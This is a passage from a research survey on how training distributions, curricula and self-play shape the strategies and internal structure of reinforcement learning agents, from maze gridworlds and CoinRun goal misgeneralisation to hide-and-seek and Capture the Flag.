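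The evidence for two clusters depends on the mix of starting states used to estimate the susceptibilities. The estimates above use the uneven mix on which the agent trained. When the team uses an even mix on the same networks, the clusters do not appear consistently in agents with α below 1. Some of the split may therefore come from the mix of states used in the measurement.

### Choosing a direction without a reason

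Agents trained at α = 1 avoid this problem because the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere. No direction has an advantage, so the agents reach the optimal policy without stopping at phase 2. The team also uses this even mix to estimate the susceptibilities.

Even so, 80 of 101 such runs (79.2%) have distinguished directions after 2,000 updates, with one in 58 runs and two in 22. A direction counts as distinguished if the 99th percentile of its states' susceptibilities in the second feedforward layer is below the 1st percentile of the diagonal states' susceptibilities. In 21 of the 22 runs with two distinguished directions, the two are neighbours, such as Right and Down, and in the remaining run they are opposites. Each of the four directions is distinguished in between 20% and 30% of runs, Left and Up slightly more often than the other two.

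Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The rules treat all four directions alike, but each network comes to treat one or two differently. Different AlphaZero training runs also settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, but those differences showed in the moves. These mice all take a shortest path to the cheese, whichever direction their networks single out.

The random starting weights largely determine which direction a run distinguishes. The team took one run that distinguished Right and another that distinguished Left, then repeated each from the same initial weights with different random episodes. In all the reported repeats, the direction was the same as in the original run. (The paper gives the number of runs per starting point as ten in one sentence and five in the next.) The test covered only two sets of starting weights, and the team does not expect the result to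 hold everywhere. The state space here is small and each update averages over many episodes, so chance differences between episodes have little influence.

The training distribution can override this choice. When the team drew 20% of the starting states only from those with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, Right became the sole distinguished direction in 60 of 100 runs. At 30%, it did so in 77 of 100. Under even training, the figure was about 15%. The team estimated these susceptibilities with the even mix so that the uneven mix would not affect the measurement itself. This is direct evidence that training data can change how a network arranges its solution without changing which solution is best.

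A harder test is to choose a target for the internal structure and calculate which training states would produce it. *Patterning* (2026) describes how to do this by working backwards from the susceptibilities. Elliott and colleagues tried it informally to change how far apart the phase 3 clusters are, but the results were not clear enough to pursue.

### Steering the network towards the wrong side

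All these measurements come from small random changes to the weights. For a check of a different kind, the team changed the activations. Suppose that the cheese is three squares to the left of the mouse. The team records the activations $a$ of one layer, moves the cheese three squares to the right of the mouse, and records the new activations $a_M$. Then they put the cheese back and add part of the difference:

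$$a \;\rightarrow\; a + s\,(a_M - a)$$

At $s=0$ nothing changes, and at $s=1$ the layer holds exactly what it would hold if the cheese were on the other side. The team looks for the smallest $s$ at which the mouse no longer prefers to step towards the cheese. For each direction, they average this threshold over the possible positions, leaving out those where the mouse did not choose correctly at $s=0$.

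A more specialised routine was expected to be harder to disturb, so distinguished directions should have higher thresholds. The table shows the average threshold for distinguished directions minus the average for the others, in 79 runs with α = 1.

| Layer steered | Mean difference | Runs with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | −0.025 | 37% |
| Convolutional block 2 | +0.009 | 54% |
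| Convolutional block 3 | +0.073 | 68% |
| Feedforward layer 1 | +0.080 | 72% |
| Feedforward layer 2 | +0.076 | 76% |

From the third convolutional block on, distinguished directions are harder to steer on average than other directions, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is modest, and it is reversed in about a quarter of runs even in the last layer tested. The effect is more consistent in runs where the team induced Right as the distinguished direction with a 20% share of Right states. The mean difference in those runs is 2.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 in evenly trained runs with a single distinguished direction.

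Random changes to weights and targeted changes to activations are different enough that their agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of the sampling. This agreement shows that the distinction between directions reflects a real difference in how the network computes its moves. It does not show that the network contains two algorithms, since a single algorithm that prefers the correct move by a wider margin in some directions would also resist steering more in those directions. It also does not locate a decision circuit, because the team steers whole layers at once.

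Another of the team's checks adds less evidence than it appears to. They sampled small changes to all the weights and averaged the resulting regret separately for each direction. Early in phase 3, this average correlates closely with the susceptibilities, at 0.77 for α = 1 and 0.87 for α = 0.6. Part of that agreement follows from the arithmetic, because the susceptibility estimator already contains the average regret from the chosen state when all weights vary, and a higher value raises the estimate.

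### Simplification under a fixed policy

During phase 3, the two clusters drift together and all the susceptibilities shrink. At α = 0.6, their spread is on average 7.1 times as large at the start of the phase as at the end. The LLC also falls in 87 of 88 runs across three values of α. In the median run, it drops to 52% of its initial phase 3 value at α = 0.5, 36% at α = 0.6 and 27% at α = 1.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that training gradually removes the split between the two routines. As evidence, they report that the LLC declines during phase 3 together with the distance between the clusters, the curvature of the regret landscape around the checkpoint, and how unevenly the four directions are harmed by small weight changes.

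The evidence that the LLC declines is strong, but the rest of the evidence varies in strength. In ten runs with α = 0.6, the distance between the clusters falls almost as steadily as the LLC. Its correlation with training time is −0.96, compared with −0.99 for the LLC. But dividing the distance by the spread within the clusters weakens the correlation to −0.52, so much of the apparent merging is part of the general shrinkage. The curvature falls in all 28 runs at α = 1, but in only 19 of 30 at α = 0.6 and 16 of 30 at α = 0.5. The correlations between the measures are weak evidence of a common cause, since any two quantities that decline over the same period will correlate.

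At α = 1, the strict criterion finds distinguished directions in 80 of 101 runs early in phase 3 but in only 2 of 97 at the end. The directions distinguished early are still harder to steer at the end of training, and the average difference has risen from 0.076 to 0.127. If training were removing a difference between routines, the difference in steering should have shrunk. Directions chosen from the final susceptibilities with a looser criterion show no significant difference. The early measurement therefore predicts the finished network's response to steering better than the final one does.

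The susceptibilities must therefore miss at least part of the asymmetry. The team leaves three explanations open: the routines may become equally complex, the weights may reorganise without becoming simpler, or all the differences may shrink proportionally until the method can no longer detect them. The steering results may have a separate cause. If the mouse's preference for the right move keeps strengthening during phase 3, all the thresholds could rise, and the gap between them would widen even if their ratio stayed the same. Comparing ratios instead of differences would test this.

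In the study of development, timing matters as much as the explanation. A researcher who applied the strict criterion only to the finished agents would find almost no distinguished directions, even though the networks still respond differently to steering in those directions.

### Does phase 2 leave a trace?

If the network keeps a routine from phase 2, agents that skipped phase 2 should lack it. This comparison is possible at α = 0.5, where 25 of 104 runs went directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

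At the end of training, the average susceptibility of the Down-Right states lies further below that of the other three diagonal groups in runs that visited phase 2 than in runs that did not. The gap also tends to be larger the longer a run stayed in phase 2 (a correlation of −0.37 between time in phase 2 and the Down-Right states' relative susceptibility). At first sight this looks like a lasting trace of what the agent learned earlier.

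But a run that spends longer in phase 2 also enters phase 3 later, which leaves less time for the clusters to merge. To separate the two effects, the team compared all runs 6,000 updates after each had entered phase 3. The difference between the groups was no longer significant ($p = 0.15$), and the correlation weakened to −0.22, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.40 to −0.02) that barely excludes zero. Most of the apparent effect of phase 2 is therefore due to the time spent in phase 3, though phase 2 may still have a weak effect.

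The steering results contradict the idea more directly. The gap in steering difficulty between Right/Down and Left/Up was larger in runs that skipped phase 2 than in runs that visited it. An inherited routine for Right and Down states should have the opposite effect, making those directions especially hard to steer in runs that visited phase 2.

| Gap in steering threshold | Skipped phase 2 (25 runs) | Visited phase 2 (79 runs) |
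|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint in phase 3 | 0.193 | 0.111 |
| End of training | 0.297 | 0.176 |

The gap also appears in the 63 runs where the susceptibilities do not mark Right or Down as distinguished, averaging 0.17 there and 0.25 in the other 41. In a statistical model of the thresholds at the start of phase 3, whether a direction is Right or Down explains 25% of the variation. Adding the susceptibilities, estimated with the even mix, raises this to 28%. At the end of training, adding them raises it from 42% to 44%. In these agents, the susceptibilities therefore help little in predicting steering once the direction is known.

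Elliott and colleagues can't tell whether the network has a simpler routine that phase 3 quickly erases, or whether the clusters appear briefly in any network that has just changed phase. They also can't explain why the gap is larger in runs that skipped phase 2. Uneven training may explain why a gap exists at all. When the cheese is in the top-left corner, the mouse can only start to the right of it, below it, or both, so every agent at α = 0.5 gets extra practice in those directions, whether or not it visits phase 2. The runs with additional Right states suggest that extra practice can have this effect, since Right became both distinguished and hard to steer in those runs, where the agents had no corner to head for.

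## How the choice of training tasks shapes strategy

When Elliott and colleagues gave their mouse extra practice from one side of the cheese, its network arranged the solution differently, although the mouse still took a shortest path. Other changes to the training tasks have more visible results. A curriculum sets which tasks an agent trains on, in what order and in what proportions. It may help the agent reach the same skill in fewer episodes, change the order in which skills appear, or change the strategy the agent ends up with. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, since an agent that learns faster may end up with the same strategy as one that learns slowly.

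### Learning a place instead of an object

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

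Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. "Go right" is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in training but to different behaviour elsewhere.

The score alone can hide the failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better hazard avoidance could explain the small difference.

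A little variety in training can be enough to prevent this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was, and it kept relying on location until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region.

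Agents can also learn proxies other than position. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape. In a third maze, the agent collected keys and was rewarded only for opening chests with them. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. The team suggests that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the true goal or that they can achieve more often along the way.

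These tests measure the behaviour of trained agents, but for CoinRun the team also examined the value function, which shares most of its network with the policy. On 950 images from the game, the estimated value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. An agent guided by the value estimate should have stayed at the wall, where the estimate was highest. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

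The policy had therefore learned something like "move right" and the value function something like "be at the wall". How one describes such an agent's goal depends on which output one examines. The team did not locate a decision circuit for either, because they changed the images and not the activations.

### Rare levels that separate two goals

Training may fail to rule out a proxy goal if the agent rarely meets situations in which the proxy fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is suboptimal for the true one. Suppose such levels make up a share $q$ of training and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average regret,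 or shortfall from the best possible return, is at most $q$. If $q$ is 0.001, training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible average return may still have produced this policy. The argument shows that standard training permits misgeneralisation, but not whether it will happen.

The proposed remedy is to train against the worst mix of levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret of policy $\pi$ over that mix. An adversary picks the mix that maximizes regret. Against a policy that pursues the proxy, it would pick only the distinguishing levels where that policy does worst, so the policy's regret would be high even if those levels are otherwise rare. If the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on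 every mix. This guarantee holds only if the agent can train on distinguishing levels and the reward there is correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, where distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the levels generated. Standard training, called domain randomisation, samples levels at random from this fixed mix. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before domain randomisation produced agents that followed the true goal.

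| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 10% |

These thresholds are specific to the tasks and lengths of training tested, but they suggest that the 2% that was enough in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere. Rare levels, like rarely tried actions, contribute little to the average policy gradient. In Cheese on a Dish, substantially longer training made agents only slightly more robust, although this explanation suggests that more training should help. Removing the streak states showed that rare states also mattered for Elliott and colleagues' mouse.

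The team compared random sampling with two ways of selecting levels by regret. The simpler one, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest regret. It sometimes draws new levels and estimates the agent's regret on each, and at other times trains the agent on stored levels. The other method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions on which regret is high.

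Both methods require a value for the best possible return on a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the team also calculated the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible in small mazes.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods trained agents to go to the cheese even when only 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the exact maximum succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When no generated levels were distinguishing, it failed unless its edits could create some.

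ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests when it used the practical estimate of regret. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return on them by chance. The best recorded return is therefore too low, which makes the estimated regret too low, and ACCEL discards the levels the agent needs. Regret-based selection thus depends on an estimate that is least reliable for skills the agent has not yet discovered.

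For Cheese in the Corner, the team also tested one agent per setting in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. As the share of distinguishing levels rose or the selection method improved, the agents found the cheese in more places. Some agents evidently found it in some places but not others, so a label such as "has learned the wrong goal" is too coarse for them.

Judging by behaviour, these experiments show that the choice of training tasks affects the final strategy. A mouse that heads for the corner resembles the one in phase 2 of Elliott and colleagues' gridworld, and random sampling might just keep agents in a similar phase for longer. Testing the agents' policies at successive checkpoints would show whether regret-based selection shortens the corner phase or removes it.

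### How PAIRED builds a curriculum

Level replay starts from levels that a generator has already produced, whereas an earlier algorithm, PAIRED, learns to build them. PAIRED, described in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), uses three networks. An adversary designs the levels, and a protagonist and an antagonist both play them. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. In the maze version, one round of training goes as follows.

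1. The adversary builds a maze. It places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the same number with a minus sign.

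The protagonist cannot change how well the antagonist plays, so it can reduce its regret only by playing better. An invented example shows which mazes give the adversary a high reward. The last column gives the reward for a simpler "minimax" adversary, which has no antagonist and is rewarded more the worse the protagonist does.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | PAIRED adversary's reward | Minimax adversary's reward |
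|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary gets its highest reward by walling in the goal, but the protagonist learns nothing from such mazes. The PAIRED adversary is rewarded for regret, the gap between the antagonist's return and the protagonist's, and it gets the most from a maze with a short detour. Faster solutions earn higher returns, so the antagonist's return is highest on the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist has learned short detours, its regret on them drops to zero and a long detour becomes the adversary's best choice, so the mazes get harder without anyone having to define difficulty.

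In theory, the protagonist's policy minimises worst-case regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly respond to it as well as they can. Dennis and colleagues note that learning among several agents does not always converge, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from their experiments.

In the maze experiments, the agent saw only the part of the maze around it and had a recurrent network for memory. PAIRED began with short paths and few obstacles and gradually increased both. The paths the protagonist could solve also grew longer, but they did not keep growing with random placement or a minimax adversary. The team then tested the finished agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials and a harder one, called Maze, in 18%. Minimax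 agents solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with random placement solved neither. The methods differed much less on simple layouts, where nearly straight paths were enough.

The team also tested a simulated hopping robot, with the adversary applying extra forces to its joints. Once the limits on these forces reached their maximum, the minimax adversary made the task impossible and the robot's reward fell to zero, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

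The maze results show that the choice of training levels changes what an agent can finally do, but not that the order of the levels matters. PAIRED agents practised on long winding paths that random placement almost never creates, so the mazes themselves may matter more than seeing the easy ones first. Training a fresh agent on the same mazes in shuffled order would test this. The fact that solved paths got longer over training is weak evidence for an effect of order, because an agent on almost any curriculum would master short paths before long ones. Dennis and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the successful agents learned to remember where they had been or just learned a better rule for following walls.

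### What an agent keeps from an earlier goal

The effect of task order is easier to study when training is split into separate stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents each learned one goal in 3 million steps. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal, which gave 96 agents trained in two stages.

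In the test, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers counted which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, some of which included a colour or shape that the agent had never seen. Training did not specify how to choose between the objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

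Agents kept much of what they had learned from the first goal. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had been rewarded for 3 million steps. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross preferred red more strongly, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but only when the goals shared a feature.

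To explain this, Brown and Young propose a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $\mathbf w$, and gives an object the value

$$v=\boldsymbol\phi\cdot S\mathbf w$$

where $\boldsymbol\phi$ lists the object's features. The matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far learning about one affects others. The higher $v$ is, the more likely the agent is to reach the object. Simulated training on a goal raises $v$ until it reaches a fixed target, $1/\tau$, and then stops. If training continues to that point, the total change is

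$$\Delta\mathbf w=\frac{1/\tau-v}{\lVert S^{\top}\boldsymbol\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{\top}\boldsymbol\phi$$

In an invented example, all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, every feature's value starts at 0, and the target value for each object is 4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross is then already worth 2 because it is red, so training on it adds only the missing 2, split evenly between red and cross.

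| Goals, in order | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The example reproduces all the main findings. The diamond keeps its value during the second stage because nothing in that stage changes it. Red gains value, and the cross ends up with half the value it would have had alone. With a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end with a value of 2 in either order. The model resembles a classic theory of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

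Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They measured how far its predictions diverged from the agents' choices. This error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing and 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal. A version that included both goals but not their order did almost as well, at 0.153. Earlier goals clearly matter, but their order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. In a stricter test, they fitted the model only to agents with one goal and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The error rose to 0.185, still below the 0.202 of the version without order.

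The study shows an effect on the agents' final preferences, as measured by their behaviour. Its training curves also give some evidence about learning speed. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents showed no drop because they already preferred a feature of the new goal. The ten numbers summarise the agents' choices, and Brown and Young did not look for anything corresponding to them inside the networks. They trained only one agent per history and used only one type of network.

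That last limitation may affect which features most influence the agent's choices. In these mazes, shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the least. The agent of Langosco and colleagues, in contrast, preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Both results can hold because a feature's salience depends on the alternatives.

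### Pretraining on component tasks

Laboratory animals rarely learn a complicated task from scratch. Trainers teach them simpler parts first, a practice called shaping. Neuroscientists who use recurrent networks as models of the brain have begun to train their networks the same way, and their work comes closest to comparing how different curricula affect a network's internal structure.

Much of the evidence concerns how quickly agents learn. In *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025), agents learned eight determiners or eight prepositions from instructions in a simulated world. Starting with the four easiest determiners cut total training episodes by 15%. Prepositions involved more combinations, and starting with four and then moving to eight took 2.87 million episodes, while starting with only two took 2.18 million. *A neural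 circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar effect. Networks that had first learned a standard choice task needed fewer trials to learn harder ones, and those that had also learned a risky version needed fewer still. That comparison counts only trials on the final task, so training as a whole may not have been shorter.

*Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) presents a theory of policy-gradient learning. It finds that pretraining an agent on the component skills makes learning a compound task faster and more robust to noise than training on the compound task directly. A speed-up is plausible because an agent learns little from a reward it rarely gets, and practicing the parts makes early success on the whole task more likely.

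Pretraining may also change which solution the network finds. Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, point out that networks start blank, unlike animals, which bring long experience to an experiment. They therefore trained recurrent networks on simple "kindergarten" tasks before the main one. A later article from the group, *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks*, applies this approach to a wagering task that rats had already learned. As the title indicates, the pretrained networks also behave more like the animals, though this is only indirect evidence that they use a similar mechanism.

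*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compares the internal activity of networks trained on a full compound task with that of networks that first practised only some of its components. The second group were then trained on the full task with all their weights frozen except those that bring in the input. They developed only part of the internal dynamics found in the first group. This is direct evidence that the choice of component tasks affects internal structure, but freezing the weights made this effect likely, because the recurrent connections could no longer learn what was missing. The mouse with extra practice on one side is a cleaner case for reinforcement learning, since all its weights remained free to change.

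Some components of a task are poor starting points for training. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* compares shaping schedules for animals and recurrent networks on a task where the correct response depends on context. When shaping used only one type of trial from the full task, both the animals and the networks settled on a suboptimal strategy that was hard to unlearn. Those trials were part of the task, just as reaching the right-hand end was part of getting the coin. But a rule that ignores context can succeed on one type of trial, so training doesn't favor a better rule until the other types are introduced.

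## How self-play and populations shape strategy

In a competitive game, the opponent is part of the task, so an agent that trains by self-play gets a harder task whenever it improves, without a designer or algorithm having to choose one. The drawback is that the agent practises only against strategies that it or other agents in the same training run already play.

### Curricula and cycles

An agent learns little from games it almost always wins or loses. Self-play avoids this by keeping the games close as both sides improve. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, and each update subtracts the agent's average reward as a baseline. If the agent wins a share $p$ of its games, the remaining signal has an average squared size of $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.01 for a beginner that beats a master once in 100 games, and 0.25 for the same beginner playing a copy of itself, which it beats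 half the time.

The opponent can also change without getting better. Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and researchers repeatedly train a new version to beat the previous one. The new versions play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each one wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth version plays the same way as the first.

Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, trains each new version against all earlier ones instead of only the latest. In the table, the first version plays rock, and each new version plays the single move that does best against the whole collection. If two moves are equally good, it repeats the previous move. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The last column shows the average score per game an opponent could get by always playing the best reply to the collection.

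| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's best average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |

After 976 versions, the figure is below 0.03. But each version still always plays one move, so it loses every game to an opponent that plays the right reply. Only a player that picks a version at random for each game is hard to beat.

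Many self-play systems use a looser version of this idea. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the agent plays against one frozen checkpoint per episode. A set share of episodes uses the latest checkpoint, and the rest use older ones chosen uniformly at random. This also gives the agent a fixed target within each episode, whereas a copy of the current policy changes with every update.

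Researchers can detect cycles by playing checkpoints from the whole run against each other. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) does this for the board game Stratego, with 22 checkpoints and 2,000 games per pair. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, so this run shows no sign of large cycles. Such a tournament cannot show how the checkpoints would fare against a strategy that none of them plays. An agent may drop a strategy that loses to its early opponents, and later versions then get no practice against it.

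### Strategies and counter-strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of an episode. After that, the hiders receive 1 at each step when all of them are hidden from the seekers and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite, and neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

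Six phases followed one another in three training runs:

| Phase | Who adapts | New strategy | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders | Lock boxes together or against walls as a shelter | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
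| Ramp defence | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter | Later |

Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. The timings are approximate, and elsewhere the paper reports that reaching ramp defence took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training.

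Starting with fort building, each new strategy counters one that the other team had just learned. Unlike the players in the rock-paper-scissors example, the hiders also keep their earlier strategies, and still build forts after they learn to lock the ramps away.

The order in which the strategies appeared suggests that the opponents drive the progress, but the team did not test this by holding one side fixed. Seekers might have needed 100 million episodes to discover ramps whatever the hiders did, because only a very specific sequence of actions with a ramp earns any reward. One could train seekers against hiders that never build forts and check whether the seekers still learn to use ramps.

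The number of phases depends on the environment and the amount of data as well as on competition. With half the usual amount of data per update, the agents needed only slightly more episodes to reach ramp defence, but with a quarter they never reached it. Removing the random walls reduced the number of phases from six to four. When each team also had only one member, there were just two phases, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. One-member teams still went through all six phases when the walls were present.

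Reward is a poor guide to these phases because one team's gain is the other's loss, so reward stays flat if both teams improve equally. The hiders' reward keeps falling after they discover surf defence, probably because small teams lack the time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues therefore counted locked objects and measured how far boxes and ramps moved. These measurements support the order of the phases, but the published dates do not show how long each transition took compared with the plateaus around it.

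To test what the agents could do outside the game, the team trained them further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from random weights and agents previously rewarded for exploring unfamiliar states.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration agents |
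| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as agents from scratch, reached slightly later |

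The last result is surprising because hiders build shelters in almost every game, so they seemed to have a general ability to build them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skill is too entangled with the rest of the hide-and-seek policy for further training to reuse it easily.

They also ran the five tests on agents from each phase. In lock and return, agents improved from phase to phase, and those from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first. Results on the construction tasks varied little with the phase, and agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as the others.

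For object counting, the team froze the network's weights and trained only a classifier on its memory, much like a probe. Agents from the first phase did far better than those from any later phase. The information evidently became harder to read as the strategies became more complex, as happened with Stockfish's material score in AlphaZero.

### Knowledge and behaviour in Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) follows its agents' internal representations more closely than most self-play studies do. The agents play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to theirs. Each agent sees only the screen image from its own viewpoint,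 and the map changes from game to game.

The team trained 30 agents together, each for about 450,000 games. Teammates and opponents came from this population, and the matching favoured agents of similar strength. For an agent $\pi_p$, the chance of drawing another agent $\pi$ was proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(P(\pi_p \text{ beats } \pi)-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\tfrac16$$

By this rule, an agent that $\pi_p$ beats in five games out of six is about seven times less likely to join the game than an evenly matched one. In a second, slower process, weak agents copied the weights, training settings and internal rewards of stronger ones, then randomly changed some of the settings and rewards. The internal rewards assign a value to each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag.

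For the probes, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which made 200 features. At several points in training, they fitted linear probes to the agent's memory in 4.5 million game situations. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 50%.

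The agent's memory first encoded information about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. This broad order makes sense because the agent has to find the flag before it can gain much from teamwork. But a teammate's situation may also be harder to work out from a first-person view, which would produce the same order.

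Some facts also became concentrated in single neurons, the network's individual units. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. The network already encoded such information after 45,000 games, but it was spread over many neurons, and no single neuron carried it until around 200,000 games. A sparse probe, like those McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero, might therefore first detect the concept much later in training than an ordinary probe would.

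The team found four highly selective neurons, meaning neurons that correctly distinguished "yes" from "no" in more than 97% of frames. It did not switch them off to see whether the agent played differently, so the finding is evidence that the distinction can be read from these neurons, but not that they form a decision circuit.

In a separate analysis of behaviour, the team cut the games into two-second clips, described each by features such as distances and flag positions, and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 clusters. Agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then almost disappeared, while defending the home base was most prominent near the end.

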